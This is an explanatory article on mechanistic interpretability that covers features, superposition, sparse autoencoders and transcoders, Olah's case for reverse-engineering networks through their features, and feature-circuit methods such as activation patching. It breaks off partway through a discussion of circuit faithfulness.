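# Finding features in a neural network's activations: why it matters for reverse-engineering the network and for locating circuits

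## What are features, circuits and attention heads?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. A language model learns these numbers in training, and nobody has a full, readable account of what they do. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally and computes with, for instance that a noun is plural. A *circuit* is a set of connected units inside the network that together produce some behaviour. Many researchers hope that a catalogue of features would make the whole network understandable, and that even one known feature can lead them to the components that produce or use it.

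### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Training sets a network's *weights*, which then stay fixed while people use the model. *Activations* are the intermediate results the network computes for each input, so they change with the input. Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the program's memory while it runs. Someone reverse-engineering a program has to work out which part of memory holds which variable, and in this comparison a feature corresponds to a variable.

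The architecture behind current language models is the transformer. It cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately. Neither replaces the vector at a position; both add to it. If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell-1$, the next layer computes

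$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_{r} \text{head}_{\ell,r}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

This running sum is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. At any depth the vector equals the original token embedding plus everything that the heads and MLPs have added so far, which lets a researcher split it up and ask what each component contributed. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that researchers can mostly fold into the neighbouring weights.)

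The residual stream has few dimensions for the amount of information it carries. An MLP computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The entries of the inner vector $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ are the MLP's neurons, and an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

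### Attention heads

In the sentence "The author near the senators is good," the model has to predict "is" rather than "are" at "senators", although the nearest noun is plural. The verb depends on the singular subject, "author", which is three tokens back. MLPs work on one position at a time, so only an attention head can move that information to "senators". The head's computation has two separable parts.

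The *QK circuit* (for "query" and "key") determines which positions the head attends to. The head computes a query $W_Q h_t$ at the current position $t$ and a key $W_K h_s$ at each position $s$ up to and including $t$. The score for position $s$ is the dot product of the query and key divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in each vector. A softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights $A_{t,s}$ that add up to one. In a head that helped with subject-verb agreement, the query at "senators" would match the key at "author", and most of the weight would fall there.

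The *OV circuit* (for "output" and "value") settles what the head copies from the attended position. It multiplies the vector there by two matrices, $W_V$ and then $W_O$, so that the head adds

$$\text{head}(h)_t = \sum_{s} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, h_s$$

to the residual stream at position $t$. In the example, $W_O W_V$ would pick out the part of the vector at "author" that encodes singular number, and the head would deposit it at "senators", where later layers could use it to make "is" more likely. The word "author" itself need not travel. Elhage and colleagues report heads that copy some mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words.

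This division of labour can cause errors in very small models. Suppose one head helps a one-layer model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the probability of "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit has no information about which preposition attended to "keep", so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this kind.

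A head is also small. It often works with 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands, so each head reads only a small part of the stream. Two heads in the same layer can use quite different parts and hardly interact.

### What counts as a feature

Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature, and Olah considers several. The easy one is that a feature is a meaningful property of the input, such as a curve or a car, that a person could put into words and that the network encodes as a direction in its activations. Olah finds this too human-centred, because it rules out any property for which people have no concept. Olah likes better a definition of features as the independent units that a representation breaks down into, whether or not anyone can name them, but concedes that it is vaguer. Another definition that doesn't depend on human concepts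 is that features are the things to which a network would ideally dedicate a neuron if it had enough neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had this definition in mind in *Toy Models of Superposition*, though they granted that it is slightly circular.

Some researchers call any function of the input a feature, but then any mixture of features is also a feature. A detector for cars seems to correspond to something real in the world, whereas a detector for "cars and cats" looks like an arbitrary combination, yet both would qualify equally. This definition would give researchers no way to identify the right units, because every way of dividing up the activations would be equally good.

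The word "feature" is also ambiguous between *content* and *vehicle*, a distinction that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) borrows from the philosophy of mind. The content is what is represented, such as singular number, and the vehicle is the pattern inside the network that represents it. Authors also use the word for different kinds of vehicle. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to single neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits.

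*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a geometric structure in the activations whose activity both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. The causal condition matters because a vector can contain information that the network never uses.

Most of the literature takes the geometric structure to be a direction. If features $1, 2, 3, \dots$ have directions $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$ and are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$, the activation is roughly the sum $x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3 + \dots$, and the dot product of the activation with $w_1$ estimates $x_1$. This is the *linear representation hypothesis*. Barez and colleagues consider it a useful approximation rather than a law, since researchers have also found concepts that networks encode in curved or otherwise nonlinear ways.

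### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

It would be most convenient if each neuron represented one feature. Some neurons come close, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

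An Effective Altruism Forum post on polysemantic neurons describes how to test whether such a neuron tracks a single property that cats and cars share, such as sleekness. A neuron for sleekness should also respond to snakes and ferrets. When researchers ran tests of this kind, the neuron responded only to cats and cars.

The usual explanation is *superposition*: the network stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. A small case shows how this can work. Put three features into a two-dimensional space, with directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. The dot product of any two of these directions is the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5. So when feature 1 is active at strength 1, reading feature 2 returns −0.5, although feature 2 is absent. That false reading is *interference*. Here it does no harm, because a ReLU turns −0.5 into zero. With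 more features active at once, things go wrong:

| Features active at strength 1 | Raw readings of features 1, 2, 3 | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature comes through perfectly, but two active at once come through at half strength, and three cancel out. Superposition therefore helps only if features are *sparse*, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

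Elhage and colleagues found such arrangements in trained networks. Their toy model compresses a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and is trained to reconstruct it as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$. Given five features and two dimensions, the model kept only the two most important features when all of them were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon interfere positively, which a ReLU alone cannot remove, so the model learned a negative bias $b$ to suppress the interference. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

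Toy networks show that superposition can happen. That it causes the polysemantic neurons in large language models is still a hypothesis, and there are other explanations. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the simple explanation that the features may be exactly perpendicular to one another but not aligned with individual neurons.

Bricken and colleagues add a case in which training favours polysemantic neurons even without superposition. The model in this case has a single on-off neuron, and there are four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$.

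### Getting a direction from labelled examples

If features are directions that need not line up with neurons, researchers have to find those directions. The simplest methods start from a concept the researcher already has in mind. For grammatical number, the researcher collects activations from many sentences with a singular subject and many with a plural one. The *difference of means* is the average of one group minus the average of the other, $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. A *linear probe* is a classifier that learns a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b$ separates the two groups as well as possible.

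The two methods can give different directions. Suppose that plurality shifts two coordinates of the activation by 1 each, and that everything else about a sentence makes them vary independently, with variances of 1 and 9. The difference of means is then (1, 1). The best separating direction corrects the difference of means for the spread within each group. It is $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ (where $\Sigma$ is the matrix of those variances), which is (1, 1/9) here because the second coordinate is too noisy to help much. More generally, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a probe as giving the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, and the difference of means as giving the direction in which activations move when the concept changes.

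In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a continuous range of directions, from the corrected direction to the plain difference of means. They tried each for reading a concept and for *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations to change the output. They used three language models and the concepts of truthfulness and sentiment, and held the side effect on unrelated text constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for reading was.

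Directions for the same concept can differ far more than that. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) looked for the direction that marks whether a model will obey the user or the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). The directions found by three standard methods had average cosine similarities between 0.02 and 0.30, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, but all three separated the cases cleanly. The fact that a direction classifies well is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

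### Learned dictionaries: sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Probes and differences of means find only what someone thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the first step takes an activation $x$ and computes how strongly each dictionary entry $i$ is active:

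$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i.$$

The second step rebuilds the activation from the directions $d_i$ of the active entries:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $W_e$, $b_e$, $b_d$ and the directions $d_i$ are all learned, by making

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

as small as possible. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second charges for activity, so most of the $f_i$ end up at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the price. Each $d_i$ has length 1. Without that restriction the SAE could dodge the charge by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match. The charge has the side effect of making strengths come out too low, and a popular variant, the top-k SAE, drops it and simply keeps the $k$ largest values.

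Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained on 8 billion activations and built dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. The entries are unlabeled, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts that activate an entry most strongly and guess what it represents.

An SAE describes a state: the same activation is both its input and its target. A *transcoder* describes a computation. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) feed it the input of an MLP and train it to predict that MLP's output:

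$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

with the loss $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. The formulas are nearly those of the SAE, but the result can stand in for the MLP and shows which properties of its input lead to which additions to the residual stream. One entry in their transcoder for the first MLP of GPT-2 small, for example, responds most to the word fragments "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it detects Eastern European and especially Polish surnames. In a blind comparison of 50 random entries from each tool, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the SAE. A *cross-layer transcoder*, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, also takes in an MLP's input but learns to predict contributions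 to the outputs of all later MLPs as well.

These tools return *dictionary features*, which may or may not match the features that the network uses. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses that different dictionaries can describe the same activity, so the decomposition is not unique.

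Two recent experiments bear on how well transcoder vectors match an MLP's true units. The network in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) has MLPs whose output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors, so its true units are known. Transcoder vectors resembled them 52.6% more closely than SAE vectors did. This test favours transcoders because the MLP already has the form they assume. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 published transcoders for ordinary language models and found that a substantial share of the entries active in late layers were close copies of single MLP neurons. Only those copies corresponded stably to something in the MLP. The other entries varied more between training runs.

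### Circuits and the experiments that test them

A circuit, in the definition of Barez and colleagues, is a part of the network's full graph of computations. Its nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. For "The author near the senators is", a circuit might consist of a feature for singular number at "author", a head that carries it to "senators" and a late MLP that turns it into a higher probability for "is". (The QK and OV circuits are circuits in a narrower sense, paths through a single head.)

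Researchers test whether a proposed part matters by intervening on it. *Ablation* replaces a unit's activation with zero, an average or some other neutral value; if the behaviour suffers, the unit was contributing. *Activation patching* replaces the activation with the one that the same unit had on a different input. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) run a model on pairs such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", then copy an internal value from the second run into the first. If the prediction changes from "is" to "are", that value carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

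A patch can also be confined to a single direction $a$ of length 1. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the activations from the two runs, the patched value is

$$h_1 + (a \cdot h_2 - a \cdot h_1)\,a,$$

which exchanges the reading along $a$ and leaves the rest alone. This gives a way to compare the methods for finding directions. On the largest model that Arora and colleagues tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, they measured how far such a swap moved the log odds towards the other answer. Directions from linear probes scored 3.42 on average, differences of means 2.91, differences of means corrected for spread 0.27 and random directions 0.01.

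The poor result for the corrected direction fits what Sadeghi and Becker found for steering. The probe's lead over the difference of means fits less well, though their claim covers only directions computed by formula, not trained probes. A fifth method, distributed alignment search, trains the direction to make the swap succeed, and it scored 9.95. But Arora and colleagues also found that it could make a model produce arbitrary input-output pairings, so a large effect from a direction found this way does not show that the network was already using it.

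## Why would reverse-engineering a network begin with its features?

Olah's case for starting with features is that people could not understand a large network in any other way. The 2022 essay that compares a network with a compiled program makes the case in four steps:

1. Nobody can understand a network by going through its inputs, because there are far too many of them.
2. The network's parameters (its weights) are a finite description of what it does on every input, just as a program's binary is.
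3. A parameter describes how one activation affects another, so it means something only to a person who knows what both activations mean.
4. The activations of a layer form a high-dimensional vector, which is again too large to understand as a whole. The reverse engineer has to divide it into parts that make sense separately, as programmers divide memory into variables.

A network's parts are its features, and Olah concludes that finding them is arguably the central task of the field.

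### Too many inputs, and too many activations

Even a very small language model has too many possible inputs to check one by one. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer with only 2.9 million parameters. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and accepts up to 1,024 tokens at a time, so there are $4096^{1024}$, or about $10^{3699}$, possible full-length inputs.

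Nearly all of these are gibberish, but Olah came to think that even the realistic inputs are too varied, though he was once drawn to the idea that only those matter. For example, any object could enter any photograph from any side, and each possibility is another way for the input to vary. Researchers can avoid the problem by studying toy networks with very few inputs, or by explaining what a network does near one input, as saliency maps do by highlighting the pixels that mattered for one image. Neither approach explains a large network as a whole.

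Programmers face the same difficulty and get around it by reading the code, which is far shorter than a table of everything the program could do. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, but compiled operating systems are also enormous, and people often manage to understand them eventually. But in a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah guessed that any interesting network is probably harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel.

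Olah points out in the same talk that the kernel differs from a network because somebody wrote source code for it, with named variables, before a compiler turned it into a binary. Training goes straight from an objective to the parameters, with no source code in between. Someone reverse-engineering a network therefore can't be sure, as they could with software, that there are variables to recover. The four premises explain why people would need features, but they don't establish that networks are made of them. Olah's essay introduces that idea as an assumption.

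The fourth premise also depends on the word "separately". A layer that represents 100 features, each either on or off, has $2^{100}$ possible states, or about $10^{30}$. Someone who can study the features one by one has only 100 things to learn. But if each feature's effect depended on the state of all the others, dividing the layer into features would save no work.

### Wheels, windows and a car

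A small example shows how much the choice of parts matters. Suppose a layer has two neurons that together represent two features, wheel and window (and ignore any nonlinearity):

$$n_1 = \text{wheel} + \text{window}, \qquad n_2 = \text{wheel} - \text{window}.$$

A unit in the next layer has the weights (2, 0), so it takes twice the value of neuron 1 and ignores neuron 2. This is a complete description of the unit, but it explains nothing, because neuron 1 has no clear meaning of its own: it gives the same value for a lone wheel as for a lone window. Substituting the features gives

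$$2n_1 + 0n_2 = 2\,\text{wheel} + 2\,\text{window}.$$

The unit's weight on a feature is the dot product of the unit's weights with the feature's direction. Here the unit's weights are (2, 0), wheel has the direction (1, 1), and window has the direction (1, −1), so its weight on each feature is 2, as one would expect of a car detector.

Now take another unit, with weights (1, 1). It uses both neurons in the layer, but its weights on the features are 2 for wheels and 0 for windows, so it responds only to wheels. The earlier unit used only one neuron but depended on both features.

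Real neurons can have several meanings, which makes the weights between them harder to interpret. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In* that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them amounts to 25 connections, which nobody can consider one at a time.

Olah thinks networks have some tendency to avoid such arrangements. Processors work on whole bytes, which encourages programmers and compilers to keep related information together in a byte. Similarly, a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons during training. This tendency is why early researchers could learn a lot by looking at single neurons.

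### The image-model circuits of 2020

The argument grew out of work on the image classifier InceptionV1. The slides of a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, show a program whose variables have names such as "is_wheel" and "is_car" but unknown definitions. Olah proposed to fill in the definitions in two "not at all easy" steps, first correctly understanding all the neurons and then the weights that connect them. The neuron was still the basic unit. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) wrote that if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, there would be a path to completely reverse-engineering networks, though they already knew that some neurons were not meaningful.

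The researchers found neurons for many properties of images, including predictable ones, such as curves, wheels and dog heads, and some surprising ones. *High-low frequency detectors*, for example, respond when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth, which seems to help the network find the edges of objects against a blurred background.

The researchers needed labels for the neurons at both ends of the weights before they could read them. To get these labels, they often used *feature visualisation*, which starts from random noise and adjusts the image until a chosen neuron responds strongly. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) likens the resulting pictures to variable names. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every location in the image, so the weights between two neurons form a small grid with one number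 for each relative position. Such a grid is just a pattern of numbers until the neurons are labelled. Once they are, the grids leading into the car neuron show that windows excite it in the upper part of its field of view and wheels excite it in the lower part.

The curve detectors are an even clearer example. One early layer of InceptionV1 has ten of them, each for a different orientation, and the network builds them mostly from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each simple curve detector to each full one. When the two have the same orientation, the strong positive weights form a curve. Simple detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve. The pattern rotates with the orientation of the full detector.

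A longer circuit detects dog heads across four layers. It has one pathway for heads that face left and another for heads that face right, and the two inhibit each other before later neurons combine them. *Zoom In* describes it as somewhat surprising that the network learned this solution, because detecting any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been much simpler.

Patterns like these are easy to over-interpret, so *Zoom In* lists seven tests of what a neuron detects. Four examine only the neuron's responses to images optimised to activate it, ordinary photographs, artificial drawings and rotated copies of the same image. The other three use the weights to check whether the neuron's inputs could produce the supposed feature, whether later neurons use it sensibly and whether a person can rebuild the circuit by hand.

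The photographs were good but imperfect evidence that the neurons detect curves. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly one of the ten neurons had responded to each. The neuron reliably responded most strongly to curves of the right orientation. But it responded to only 11% of the samples in the full dataset, usually weakly, and the weak responses were harder to classify. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output.

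Cammarata and colleagues attribute the remainder to labelling errors and noise. They traced some of the unexplained responses back to the previous layer and found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. That evidence isn't fully independent, because the previous layer consists partly of the network's own curve and line detectors. In a more controlled test with artificial drawings, the best drawings produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average, although tiny changes in a curve's angle or radius could change the response dramatically.

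The most convincing test was to rebuild the circuit. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), the researchers set the weights of an artificial network by hand, using only the ideas they had learned from studying InceptionV1. The new network's curve neurons responded to drawn curves in approximately the same way as InceptionV1's across a range of radii and orientations. This would have been unlikely if the researchers had misunderstood the original weights.

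This work covered only ten neurons and took months, though the team had expected it to take a week. The team argues that the basics of a neuron family are usually visible at a glance and that only a complete account takes this long. Studying neurons one by one also missed some curve detectors. The ten detectors did not cover all orientations evenly, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find others that fill in some of the missing angles.

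*Zoom In* describes a similar problem in InceptionV1. After building a clean car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. The researchers had to follow a feature that no longer had its own neuron, which is why the 2022 version of the argument is about features rather than neurons.

### When the inputs and outputs are enough

Olah allows one exception to the fourth premise. Transformers with attention heads but no MLPs don't require anyone to interpret the activations in the middle, because one can multiply the matrices together and describe the model entirely in terms of the tokens that go in and the predictions that come out. In a one-layer model of this kind, the scores for the next token after position $t$ are

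$$W_U W_E\, x_t + \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_{s} A_{t,s}\, W_U W_O W_V W_E\, x_s.$$

Here $x_s$ indicates which token is at position $s$, $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, and $W_U$ turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The product $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ is a large table, and each entry gives how much attending to one token raises or lowers the score of another. The attention weights $A_{t,s}$ also depend on a table of token pairs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues used such tables to find the "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" head.

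This is a real exception, but the third premise still holds. People can read the table's entries only because they already know what the tokens at both ends are, so the tokens take the place of features. The method also stops working once there is an MLP, because ReLU makes the effect of one input depend on the others, and the matrices on either side of it no longer combine into a fixed table.

### Features or modules first?

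Olah argues that variables make it possible to understand a program, and calls the idea of a program whose memory did not divide into coherent variables "terrifying". Some people think the key to understanding networks is instead modularity, the division of a system into parts that do separate jobs. Programmers rely on modularity too, and a program written as one giant function would be difficult to follow, but Olah thinks modularity only makes a program easier to understand.

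Olah bases this reply on experience with programs and offers no experiment with networks to support it. It is still persuasive on one point. If somebody found a module inside a language model that did a single job, its inputs and outputs would be vectors, and they would have to know what those vectors represented to say what the job was. Finding modules first helps only when their inputs and outputs are already familiar, as tokens are.

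Features alone may not make a large network manageable. Olah describes them as the ultimate kind of modularity, since each parameter would connect two known features and people could consider it on its own. But there might be billions of these connections. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, concedes that there may turn out to be too many features to understand, and hopes that the features are themselves organised. The curve detectors are encouraging because a person who understands one understands most of what matters about the other nine.

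There is also some evidence that features group into something like modules. In image models with separate branches, similar neurons tend to collect in the same branch. The pattern breaks down in later layers, where Olah suspects that superposition hides it. If so, researchers would need to find the features before they could see the modules.

### Does a feature have a meaning before its uses are known?

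The third premise seems circular. Olah writes that a statement such as "y = x + 5" is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y are, but also that x and y ultimately get their meaning from the operations that use them. If weights and features depend on each other for their meaning, it is hard to see how anyone could finish with the features before starting on the weights.

In practice, the researchers began with only a guess about each feature. They guessed what a neuron detected from the images that activated it, used the guess to interpret the weights, and corrected it if the weights made no sense. One neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1 seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded to curves at two other angles. More photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, and *Curve Detectors* reclassifies it as a detector for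 tilted circles in three dimensions.

When an audience member at the 2023 talk asked about the labels, Olah replied that the pictures are only variable names and that the definitions are in the weights. Checking that a car detector really combines windows and wheels means checking the window and wheel detectors, then whatever they depend on, and so on back to the pixels if necessary. This reasoning isn't circular, because the meaning of the pixels doesn't depend on anything else in the network.

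Skipping this check can lead to serious mistakes. *Interpretability Dreams* describes a layer that has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes but not yet for dog heads. A linear probe would find a direction there that predicts dog heads very accurately, because snouts, fur and eyes together predict them. It would be wrong to conclude that the layer represents dog heads, since the network has not yet combined these parts into a head. A researcher can thus find a candidate feature before knowing how the network uses it, but can't confirm until then that the network treats it as a unit.

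Reverse-engineering can also begin with the weights instead of the features. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections, and then pruned the models down to the parts responsible for particular simple tasks. The neurons in the resulting circuits often corresponded to natural concepts, although nobody had searched for features. This doesn't show how to understand models trained in the ordinary way. Turner and colleagues also cite a replication in which such circuits were small and readable but could misrepresent the model's computation.

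### Needed, but perhaps not enough

Even if all four premises are correct, they show only that people need features to read the weights, not that knowing the features will make the weights readable. *Curve Detectors* makes complete reverse-engineering conditional on meaningful connections as well as meaningful neurons.

A unit's weights on features can be misleading. In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees to one another, the feature directions add up to zero. A later unit's weight on each feature is the dot product of the unit's weight vector with that feature's direction, so its three weights must also add up to zero. No unit can therefore respond to the first feature alone, because that would require weights of 1, 0 and 0. A unit that reads along the first feature's direction has weights of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A researcher with a perfect list of features would conclude that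 features 2 and 3 inhibit the unit, when the inhibition is only a by-product of squeezing three features into two dimensions.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such by-products *interference weights* and suggest that they may be the fundamental obstacle to understanding whole models through their weights. Ignoring small weights doesn't solve the problem, because interference weights can be as large as the connections that matter.

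Turner and colleagues found a clear case of interference in their one-layer model. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", the model has to predict the final "E". On the direct path from the current token to the prediction, the largest weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. A badly chosen feature can't explain this weight, because it connects one token to another. In attention-only models, then, knowing the inputs and outputs removes the need to find features, but it doesn't remove the interference.

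They then tried to interpret the whole model. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 dictionary features and calculated every weight between tokens, positions, features and predictions. This turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. The model's prediction loss was about 3.3 at the end of training. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on its output raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Keeping only 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model had parameters, badly hurt performance.

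The remaining weights were not mostly noise either. In a random sample, 47.6% of all the weights improved the model's predictions on average, though about 2.4% of all the weights provided 90% of the benefit. That 2.4% is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model, which has only one layer.

Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading circuits from the weights. They suspect that they chose the wrong units, since some of the transcoder's features were polysemantic and the tokens might be better divided into properties such as language or part of speech. If so, the argument for starting with features would still hold, but it would be harder to test, because any failure to read the weights could mean that the researchers had not yet found the right features.

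Work on image models had already revealed a different difficulty with features that are several layers apart. InceptionV1's boundary detectors respond to a change from fine detail to smoothness in either direction. Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights across the intermediate layer to see how detectors of fine detail affect the boundary detectors. The result was close to zero, because fine detail on a given side excites a boundary detector for one direction of change and inhibits it for the other, and the two effects cancel. The researchers knew the features at both ends, and the influence between them was strong, but to see it they had to look at particular images or treat the two directions separately.

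## How are features linked into a circuit?

Reading the weights between all of a network's features at once has not worked well even in a one-layer model. Most work on feature circuits therefore looks only for the dictionary features that matter for one behaviour, or even one prompt, and estimates how they influence one another there. Some researchers keep the model as it is, describe its activations with SAEs and estimate the effect of changing each feature. Others replace the MLPs with transcoders, which makes the influence of one feature on another simple enough to calculate.

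### Circuits made of SAE features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, took the SAE approach with a small language model, Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream of each layer. An SAE never reconstructs an activation $x$ exactly, so they kept the remainder $\epsilon(x)$ as a separate term:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + \epsilon(x).$$

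Including the remainder makes the sum equal the original activation, so the model's output stays the same. Marks and colleagues could therefore treat each feature strength $f_i$ at each token position as a node in the model's computation, and each remainder as an *error node*. The remainders accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

To score a node, they compare two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and choose a number $m$ that captures the behaviour, here $\log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$. They run the model on "The teacher", patch in the node's value $a_{\text{patch}}$ from "The teachers", and call the resulting change in $m$ the node's *indirect effect*:

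$$\text{IE}(a) = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Patching every feature in turn would take one run of the model per feature, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from the gradient of $m$. The simplest estimate,

$$\text{IE}(a) \approx \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}),$$

needs only two forward runs and one backward run for all the nodes together.

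The gradient can give a poor estimate when $m$ does not respond smoothly. Suppose $m = \text{ReLU}(a - 1)$ and the patch raises $a$ from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Marks and colleagues found the simple estimate accurate for most nodes but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream. They therefore averaged the gradient over ten evenly spaced points between the two activations. In the example, the gradient is 1 at seven of the ten points and 0 at the rest, so the estimate becomes 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

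They score edges with a similar approximation. By the chain rule, the effect that passes directly from an earlier node to a later one is roughly the change in the earlier node, times the later node's sensitivity to the earlier node, times $m$'s sensitivity to the later node. The circuit consists of the nodes and edges whose scores exceed chosen thresholds.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Marks and colleagues tested their circuits on subject-verb agreement. In two of their four sentence types, the verb directly follows its subject, in a main clause ("The parents") or inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"). In the other two, a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like") or a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars") separates the subject from the verb.

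*Faithfulness* measures how much of the behaviour a circuit $C$ produces by itself. Let $m(C)$ be the average of $m$ when the researchers fix every node outside $C$ at its average value, $m(M)$ the average for the full model $M$, and $m(\varnothing)$ the average when they fix every node. Then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

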